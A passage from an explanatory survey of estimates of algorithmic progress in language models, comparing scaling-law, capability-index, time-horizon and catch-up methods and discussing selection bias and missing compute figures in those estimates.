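All but one of the central estimates are between 7.8 and 9.1 months. The exception, 3.5 months, comes from dropping about 90 models, which also greatly widened the interval. But these checks all use essentially the same models and nearly the same formula, so their agreement cannot rule out an error they share.

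The preferred formula sets the irreducible loss to zero because the data were insufficient to estimate it reliably. When Ho and colleagues fitted it instead, the estimate was also close to zero, although the true value must be higher, so this check does little to show what the halving time would be with a realistic irreducible loss.

They also tried the fixed-threshold method, using the loss of an earlier language model as the threshold. In the first version of the paper, the halving time was 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's loss, 5.9 months for GPT-2's and 6.9 months for Gopher's. The published version instead gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi. The researchers preferred the fitted formula because each of these trends is based on only a few models.

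Changes in how developers trained and tested their models are another source of error. In the fit, a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, and Ho and colleagues argue that evaluation methods are unlikely to have changed enough each year to explain this. But a one-off change can have a much larger effect. In one experiment they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That equals almost four years of progress at 10% a year, although part of the drop may have come from training on text that resembled the test.

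In another experiment, splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. Longer passages also help, because the model can use more of what came before to predict the next token. The researchers roughly estimate that the yearly fall in loss from longer passages was 10 to 60% as large as the fall they attributed to algorithmic progress. They consider longer passages partly an algorithmic achievement, since several innovations made them practical.

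### The value of the Transformer

Ho and colleagues estimated the value of the Transformer by multiplying both penalties by a constant for models that use it and leaving the formula unchanged for other models. The sample contained 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks.

In the first version, the Transformer lowered the loss by 4.6%, a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). Doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 1.7%, given the exponents above and the best split between parameters and data, so a 4.6% reduction takes more than two and a half doublings.

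The published version raised the estimate to 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. In both versions, the gain is equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Epoch AI estimates that switching to Chinchilla's split between model size and data was worth 8 to 16 months of progress.

These estimates of the Transformer's value apply to a training run of 10^25 FLOP, far larger than almost any in the sample. At 10^22 FLOP, the published estimate is somewhat lower, at 8.4. The constant includes the effect of anything else that tended to differ between Transformers and older models, such as how developers split text into tokens. The comparison could also understate the Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks, because that advantage may grow with the length of the passage and the researchers did not control for length.

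They also tried to measure progress among the other architectures alone. The central estimate was similar, at 8.8 months, but the sample was too small to show that these models had become more efficient at all.

### Parameter efficiency or data efficiency

The coefficients in the first table suggest that nearly all the progress came from better use of data. In the published version, the estimated contribution of parameter efficiency is almost always 0%. But the evidence for this split is very weak.

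Neither time coefficient in the first version is statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from −0.058 to 0.032 for parameters and from −0.002 to 0.080 for data. When the researchers refitted the formula to resampled data, if one coefficient was higher, the other was usually lower. Their combined effect was much more stable, so the halving time of compute can be significant even though neither coefficient is.

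The reason is that each language model provides only one loss, and a steady fall in either penalty can explain why newer models have lower losses. The two explanations predict different losses for models with unusually many parameters or unusually much data, but the differences are small compared with the noise. In cross-validation, a formula with progress only in parameter efficiency predicts almost as well as one with progress only in data efficiency.

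The split between parameter efficiency and data efficiency can be unreliable. In one variant, Ho and colleagues counted repeated passes over the same text as extra data, and the central coefficients gave implausible estimates for both, with parameter efficiency falling by about 40% a year and data efficiency rising more than 20-fold.

Ho later conceded in a newsletter post for Epoch AI that the split was "pretty weak evidence" that data mattered more, because the intervals were so wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gain to parameter efficiency. He found the overall rate much more stable.

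Even a reliable estimate of data efficiency would not separate better data from better algorithms. A model might need fewer tokens because its developers chose cleaner text or because a better training method helped it learn more from each token, and both have the same effect in the formula.

### A wider interval

Ho and colleagues revised their estimates before the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The published abstract still gives a halving time of about 8 months, but the interval is now 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 3× per year, with a range of 1.5× to 64×, the figures Epoch AI now uses.

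The wider interval seems to come mostly from a different choice of headline figure, though Ho attributes it to updated data. The earlier interval of 5 to 14 months came from the preferred formula alone, while the new one pools the results of many formulas and so includes uncertainty about which formula is right. In the first version, pooling had already given a range of 1.5 to 17.6 months. With the updated data, the preferred formula alone gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

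The pooled range reflects the uncertainty better because the leading formulas have such similar cross-validation errors. Its confidence level is unclear, because the abstract calls it a 90% interval and the body of the paper calls nearly the same range a 95% interval.

The fastest estimates are hard to believe. At 64× a year, the compute needed for a given result would have fallen by a factor of about 10^16 in nine years, but the training compute of the models in the sample varies only by a factor of about 10^8. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of such fast rates, which they include for transparency.

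Whitfill also found an error in the study's code. According to Ho's post for Epoch AI, it did not change the numbers very much.

### The 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues estimate that, from 2014 to 2023, better pretraining methods improved performance as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. Their sample starts in 2012, but the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014.

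A 22,000-fold gain takes 14.4 halvings. At the headline rate of exactly 8 months each, these would take 9.6 years, slightly longer than the nine years from 2014 to 2023. At the pooled estimate of 7.5 months, they would take nine years. Over eleven years, an 8-month halving time would give a gain of about 93,000-fold. The next table shows how much the total for 2014 to 2023 depends on the halving time.

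| Halving time | Source | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 months | preferred formula, published version | about 210,000× |
| 7.5 months | pooled formulas, published version | about 22,000× |
| 8.0 months | rounded headline | about 12,000× |
| 8.4 months | preferred formula, first version | about 7,400× |
| 22 months | slow end of the published interval | about 30× |

The two central estimates from the preferred formula differ by only 2.3 months, but the total gains they imply differ by a factor of almost 30. The 22,000-fold gain is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

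The 22,000-fold gain is also an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the sample shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues would not expect one to, because early researchers probably did not train language models with enough compute for such a large reduction to be possible. They add that some older methods work relatively well in small models and some newer ones help only in large models, so the figure does not mean that a tiny modern model could match a large old one. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total from individual innovations and could account for a 6,930-fold gain over the same period.

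The 8-month rate describes pretraining up to 2023, so it leaves out gains from post-training, such as learning from human feedback and the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Most of the models used to estimate it were trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

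## Models since 2023: estimates from capability scores

Loss on old text collections misses much of the benefit of post-training, which can greatly improve a model's answers to mathematics questions without lowering its loss on Wikipedia articles. Researchers studying models released since 2023 therefore usually measure capability with benchmarks.

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. GPT and its far more capable successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a pronoun refers to. In each case, the test can't show which of the two models is better. A capability index solves this by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

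### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande to fix the scale, then chose the remaining values that best matched all the scores at once.

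On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and that they would score 23% and 88% on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3. The same difference in capability therefore produces a much larger gap in scores on the harder benchmark than on WinoGrande, which is easy for both models. The method can also compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks. The analysis includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, to strengthen these links.

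The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit used neither dates nor training compute, so the steady rise is not built into the method.

A single number cannot describe everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests identifying where photographs were taken. Developers may also tune their models for well-known tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with ones they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

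### From capability scores to compute

To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They then calculated b for other models and tracked how it rose among the most capable ones. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

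Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 1× to 50× (range across families) |

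The main estimate is 6× a year, but it depends heavily on k. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models grows 5× a year. With k at 0.168, that growth accounts for about 0.27 of the 0.55 units gained each year and leaves 0.28 for better algorithms and data, which implies a gain of about 5×. With k at 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.19 units and leaves 0.36. Gaining each of those remaining units by scaling alone would also take a larger increase in compute, so the implied gain rises to about 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why k was so low for LLaMA 3.1 and trusted that result less.

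Other analyses of the data gave different estimates. Tracking the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones gave 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. Estimating k from every model with known training compute, ignoring release dates, gave 2.7× (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×). That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the benefit of better methods to compute.

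They also tried an ordinary regression that predicts capability from compute and release date. It gave an estimate of 20× a year (95% interval 7× to 40×). Because compute and release date rise together, the regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

Like the earlier scaling-law study, all these versions assume that the gain is the same at any scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this assumption because past gains have mostly favoured large training runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledged that the gain might depend on scale but had too little data to test this.

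### Time horizons and pairs of models

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reached a lower estimate with a different measure of capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, a 3.3-fold increase each year.

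Their model assumes that the time horizon grows in proportion to effective compute raised to some power γ. In terms of logarithmic growth rates,

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

For OpenAI, they found that compute for research and training had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. If both grow 3.3× a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 5.9× a year with γ at 0.4, 3.3× with γ at 0.5, and 2.2× with γ at 0.6. These values of γ are illustrative. As in the LLaMA analysis, the result depends on how much a model gains from compute alone.

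Whitfill and colleagues checked the relationship in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, although the benefit of extra compute seemed to shrink for the largest models. Meta had trained Llama models of different sizes on the same text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. Adjusting for this improved the fit. They estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. Epoch AI later rounded this to 3× in a list of estimates and gave a 95% interval of 2× to 40×.

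A simpler check is to compare two models trained with about the same amount of compute. Epoch AI did this with GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model did much better on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among older GPT models to convert the improvement into an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to between 32× and about 3,100× over five years. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares Qwen models at equal compute and finds gains of about 1× to 10× a year, with higher rates over longer periods.

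### The cheapest model at each capability level

Applying the fixed-threshold method to recent models gives much higher estimates. In an appendix, Ho, Denain and colleagues divided their scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide, ten of which had enough data to fit a trend. The compute required fell by a median of about 10× a year, but the results ranged from 2× to 400×.

They considered this method unreliable because each line is based on so few models. Two models released close together can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

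Aaron Scher made this his main method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that the LLaMA-based estimate rests on even less data, since k comes from only 12 models. He measured capability with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each capability level, he fitted a line through the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach at least that score. The table gives five of his results.

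| Minimum index score | Dates of models | Models in the trend | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 35 | January to September 2025 | 5 | 26× |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 60 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 5.7× |

The median across all levels was 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also calculated an average on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the levels he trusted more, and got 57×, which he rounded to 60×. Removing the level that starts at 45, while leaving his other weights unchanged, lowers this average to about 25×.

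As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models released 7.5 months apart. He estimated that the newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about an eleventh of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, and it scored higher. That is equivalent to a 47-fold reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and generated about seven times as much text during the tests, so some of its advantage came from the compute used to run it.

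### The dispute over inefficient starting points

A critic objected that the high estimates came from including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A trend that starts from such a model falls steeply when a more efficient developer reaches the same level, even if nobody has discovered anything new. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score at least 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week later with far less estimated compute.

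Scher removed both models and repeated the analysis. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Without Grok 3, the slope for the 45 level was still over 3,000× a year, so that model alone did not explain the extreme result. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but thought the average had fallen a lot given that only two models were removed.

Scher had no compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which came out before Grok 3 and may have reached the same level with less compute. Including o1 could have given the trend a lower starting point and a gentler slope. The reply therefore shows that these two models do not account for the high estimates, but not that the other trends start from efficient models.

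By the end of the exchange, Scher and the critic disagreed much less than their opening positions suggested. The critic agreed that 3× a year was too low for models catching up with earlier ones. Both then predicted the least compute any model would need to reach an index score of 65 by 29 September 2026. Their baseline was a DeepSeek model that had needed an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. Scher predicted a 20-fold reduction and the critic about a 13-fold one. Scher's overall estimate was also 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

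### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given level of compute. Catch-up progress can be faster because developers can train on the outputs of existing models, copy published methods, and pursue an approach with more confidence once someone else has shown that it works.

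Catch-up is also faster when the first model to reach a capability was trained inefficiently, even if the best methods have not improved. Suppose one company reaches a new capability with 10^26 FLOP when a more efficient rival could have used 10^25. If the rival does so a month later, the least compute used to reach that capability falls tenfold with no change in the best methods. The critic proposed reporting one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

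The distinction also affects which models to include. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, because the compute figures for those models omit the teacher model. Scher kept them because companies trying to catch up will use whatever models they can. Including distilled models made little difference to the Rosetta Stone estimate, which was then about 5× a year. But companies often do not disclose distillation, so some distilled models may have remained in both samples.

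Catch-up progress matters most for rules based on training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year and warns that dangerous models could eventually be trained on small, unmonitored clusters. The compute needed to match the capability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 10^24 FLOP in 4.2 years at 3× a year, or in 1.1 years at 60×.

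GPT-5, an example of frontier progress, scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. With k at 0.168, the score difference is equivalent to about 28 times the compute. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so the gain includes the effect of extra compute at the time of use.

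### The gain from reasoning models

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much algorithmic improvement comes from reasoning. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The gain was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

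They repeated this for other pairs of models and for two sets of mathematics problems. The gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. Some pairings are guesses. For example, they assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The estimate may also be too low, because the GPT models used for the curve had benefited from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, which would make extra compute look more effective than it was.

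Longer answers account for part of the gain. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor. Extended thinking increased its output a further 10 to 20 times. Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training and extended thinking contributed about equally to the gain.

The benefit of reasoning also varies by task. About 10% of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning seemed to help little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken, which are both probably harder to train for than mathematics. The index leans towards mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, so estimates based on it may overstate progress on other work.

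The 10× is a one-off gain, equivalent to about two years of progress at 3× a year. If developers made that gain in a single year, the estimated rate for that year would be much higher than the long-run rate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the Rosetta Stone method with a different scale. Epoch finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This shows that capability grew faster, but it doesn't by itself show that algorithmic progress did, because compute was growing too.

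### The estimates side by side

The table adds the estimate from the previous section for comparison.

| Source | Period | Training stage | Method | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | Scaling law with a time term | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | Index, with k from model families | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
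| Same | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining | Lowest compute in each band | 10× | 2× to 400× (across bands) |
| Scher for MIRI | 2023–2025 | Pretraining and post-training | Lowest compute at each level | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%, around his overall estimate of 20×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Mostly pretraining | Time horizons | 3× to 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
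| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2020–2025 | Pretraining and post-training | Two models with equal compute | 2× to 5× | not given |
| Ho and Berg for Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | Post-training | Reasoning models and their predecessors | 10×, one-off | 1× to 100× (across comparisons) |
| Ho for Epoch AI | February 2026 | All training | Personal judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The intervals overlap, but most are so wide that the overlap only weakly supports any central figure. The studies are also not independent, because several use Epoch AI's compute estimates and many of the same models. The largest gap in the data is post-training compute, which companies publish little about even though the benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training. Scher's compute figures, for example, generally cover only pretraining, which makes models with heavy post-training look more efficient than they were.

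Ho's best guess, after trying to allow for post-training, is 10× a year, with an interval from 2× to 50×. Those bounds correspond to halving times of 12 months and about 2 months. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his estimate could change from day to day. An estimate of severalfold progress a year is easier to defend than any particular number within that range.

Newer publications have not narrowed the range of estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives about 1.6× a year, but it holds the data and model size fixed, so it leaves out gains that the capability-based estimates include. The later work on Epoch AI's list includes no new estimate of the yearly rate.

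Estimating algorithmic progress for the leading models of 2026 would require knowing their training compute. Epoch AI gives capability scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but there appears to be no public compute figure for any of them. Outsiders can therefore measure how much the best models have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and data.

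## Selection bias and other errors in the estimates

Most of the fitted estimates treat algorithmic progress as a remainder. Researchers measure how much capability has improved, subtract the part they attribute to extra training compute, and credit the rest to better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress, which also wrongly includes anything else that raises scores over time.

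### Developers with different methods

In the formula from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill points out that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025. He therefore adds a term to each effective quantity:

N_eff = N × e^(gt + u)

D_eff = D × e^(ht + v)

As before, g and h are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The new terms, u and v, measure how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that date. They average zero and have no trend over time. The scaling law becomes

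L = E + A/(N × e^(gt + u))^a + B/(D × e^(ht + v))^b

Researchers know N, D and t for each model, but not u or v. Whitfill expects u and v to be related to the size of the training run, because developers choose that size after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. If they were unrelated to it, not knowing them would only add noise to the estimates.

To find its effect, he assumes an infinitely large model and no irreducible loss, which leaves only the data penalty. Taking logarithms gives

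ln L = ln B − b ln D − bht − bv

The fitted formula leaves out the last term. If developers with more data also have better methods, their loss is lower for two reasons, but the fit attributes the whole difference to data, which makes the estimate of b too high. The estimated rate of progress is the time coefficient, bh, divided by b, so it is too low. If developers with more data have worse methods, the estimate of b is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

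Whitfill's result for the size of the error can be rearranged into a short formula. Let d be the yearly growth rate of training data, and let r be the amount by which v rises with each unit of ln D among models of the same date. Then

estimated rate = (h + d)/(1 + r) − d

The estimate equals the true rate, h, only if r is zero. The formula holds if r is above −1, which means that models with more data still have lower losses on average. The formula gives the estimate for an unlimited number of models, so a larger sample does not remove the bias.

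### An invented example with two developers

Suppose better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year and developers multiply training compute by 4, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A researcher estimates the effect of compute by comparing two models released at the same time, one trained with 10 times as much compute as the other.

If the larger developer's algorithms are also 3 times as efficient, its model has 30 times the effective compute. The researcher sees only the tenfold difference in compute and attributes the whole improvement to it. A 12-fold growth in effective compute over a year then looks like the result of a 5.4-fold increase in compute, because 10^(log 12/log 30) is 5.4. Developers used 4 times as much compute, so the researcher attributes the remaining factor of 1.3 to algorithms.

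If the larger developer's algorithms are a third as efficient, its model has only 3.3 times the effective compute of the smaller developer's. This makes extra compute seem less useful than it is, so a year's improvement looks like the result of a 116-fold increase in compute. Dividing by the actual 4-fold increase leaves a factor of 29 for algorithms.

| Larger developer's algorithms | Difference in effective compute | Apparent progress per year |
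|---|---|---|
| 3 times as efficient | 30× | 1.3× |
| Equally efficient | 10× | 3× (correct) |
| A third as efficient | 3.3× | 29× |

The same threefold difference in methods makes the estimate about 2 times too low in one case and almost 10 times too high in the other. Underestimating the effect of compute causes the larger error because the calculation divides by that effect.

### The direction and size of the bias

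Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since skill in handling data tends to go with other technical skill. But a company with much better algorithms might lead the market with a modest dataset and have no reason to pay for a larger one. Whitfill does not claim to know which case is more common.

His only evidence about the direction of the error suggests that the published estimate is too high. Controlled experiments that keep the algorithm the same give a data exponent of about 0.37, while the fit to published models gave 0.04. If the experimental value is right and the time coefficient is unchanged, the growth rate is overstated by a factor of about nine. Progress of 3× a year would become about 1.13× a year, and a halving time of 8 months would become six years.

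Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Under his equations, selection strong enough to reduce the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04 would also have raised the time coefficient, which the calculation leaves unchanged. Correcting both would make algorithmic progress negative if training datasets had grown by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster, from the 22.9 billion tokens Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion in 2022. Selection bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the exponents, and the factor of nine is not a corrected estimate of progress.

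Whitfill also ran simulations using the study's real dataset sizes and dates. He set the true growth rate of data efficiency at 45% a year and varied the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality, with 1,000 runs for each value. The estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume, and he warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

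### How much developers differ

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated these differences directly, using a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The regression predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer.

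By one estimate, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too imprecise to distinguish those companies from small developers. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer, even after adjusting for release period. Models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

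These differences are more than large enough to cause serious bias, but the evidence on the direction of that bias is weak. Developers of larger models seemed to be less efficient, which would make progress look too fast, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

Controlling for the developer removes only differences that stay constant across a developer's models. If a company reserves its best methods for its largest models, the regression still overestimates the effect of compute. The results also depend heavily on the choice of models. The table converts the published coefficients into yearly rates, using the roughly 19 months between the middle of the first release period and the middle of the last. The effect of compute is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers.

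| Models included | Number | Effect of 10× compute | Shared progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 3.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 1.6× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.4× |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 11× |

The estimates of 1.6× and 1.4× are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The highest rate comes from the group in which extra compute seemed to help least, as in the invented example. Selection could explain this pattern, but methods may also have improved faster for large models.

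### Compute and time rise together

Training compute for leading models doubled roughly every six months over the period that *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers, while methods also improved. If every model had followed the compute trend exactly, its release date would have determined its compute, and no statistical method could have separated the contribution of compute from that of algorithms.

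Because compute and time are correlated, researchers learn the effect of compute from models that used unusually much or little for their date. The correlation does not by itself push the estimate up or down, but it makes the estimate less certain. It also makes the estimate depend on comparisons between large and small developers, where selection bias is most likely.

Comparing models within one family, as Ho, Denain and colleagues and Whitfill and colleagues did, avoids both problems. But researchers must then apply results from a few families to all others, and Whitfill and colleagues warn that theirs may not hold for other models.

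### Missing and mistaken compute figures

Companies rarely disclose the training compute of their leading models. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues relied on one website's estimates of model size and training data, which they acknowledged were very uncertain. When they left out those models, scale remained the main source of improvement among the best models.

Random errors in compute figures usually make progress look faster than it is, because they reduce the measured effect of compute on capability. With the growth rates in the invented example, errors that reduced the measured effect by a fifth would make true progress of 3× a year look like 5.6×.

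Systematic errors in compute figures bias the trend only if they change over time. If every published figure were half the true value, the trend would be the same. But suppose the figures cover all of the compute for older models and only half of it for models released two years later, because developers have expanded post-training and the figures leave it out. The estimated annual rate of progress would then be about 1.4 times the true rate. Leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic training data has the same effect, as does leaving out the teacher model's compute in distillation.

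Estimates based on pretraining loss probably err in the opposite direction, because they leave out post-training. According to Epoch AI, the main estimate for post-training is Anthropic's figure of 3× per year, which the company calls informal and does not explain.

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they lacked data on the compute those models use while answering. When these models were included, scale accounted for less of the progress among the best models, so excluding them probably lowers the estimated contribution of better methods.

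### Tuning for benchmarks

Developers can train a model for the kinds of question that appear in well-known benchmarks, which raises its score more than its usefulness elsewhere. If they do more of this each year, estimates based on benchmarks overstate progress. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks. He could not quantify the effect.

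Results for mathematics suggest that developers' targeting of particular tests affects some estimates. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress over their study period produced an 11-fold gain on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. The efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold on MATH Level 5 and 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics, though real improvements in mathematical training would produce the same pattern.

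Measures of loss have a similar weakness, because developers can change how they prepare the test text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a case in which undoing formatting quirks in WikiText-103 lowered perplexity by about 10%, as much as a year of estimated progress. To save compute, researchers testing larger models often gave them less preceding text for some predictions, which could instead raise perplexity by about 10%.

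### Which models enter the data

Researchers can include only models that somebody has trained, tested and described, so failed training runs are unlikely to appear in the data. The 2024 study drew mainly on published papers, and when a paper reported ten or more models, the researchers prioritized those with the lowest perplexity.

If this selection were equally strict every year and at every size, it would make all methods look better without changing the trend. But a small model may attract attention only if it performs unusually well, while a very large one attracts attention anyway. The large models in the sample would then have worse methods on average than the small ones, and progress would look too fast. Progress would look too slow if companies approved large runs only after promising small experiments. The direction of the bias is therefore unclear.

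Trends based on the model that used the least compute at each capability level don't require estimating the effect of compute, but they have their own selection problem, which is behind the dispute over Grok 3 and Llama.

### Better data and experiments

If developers disclosed more, many of the errors in compute figures could be corrected. Broader tests that developers had not seen would reduce the effect of benchmark tuning. Data on more models would reduce the uncertainty caused by compute rising over time, but only if some of those models used much more or much less compute than was typical for their date.

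None of this would remove selection bias. Researchers cannot tell from published models, for example, how GPT-4 would have performed if OpenAI had trained it with ten times the compute and the same methods. Whitfill proposes experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or a natural experiment in which something changes developers' compute but not the quality of their algorithms. A delay in chip deliveries might qualify, but a company short of chips might work harder on efficient methods, and the delay would then affect both.

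Ho has accepted much of the criticism. In his February 2026 post for Epoch AI, he called the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods "clearly false". He added that the growth rate might be up to nine times lower than his study estimated, which would be "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks severalfold progress each year is likely, because different approaches and individual comparisons suggest it.

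One of those comparisons, between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, only partly avoids the problem. It takes the effect of compute from older GPT models, as the estimate for reasoning models does, so its result may also be too low.

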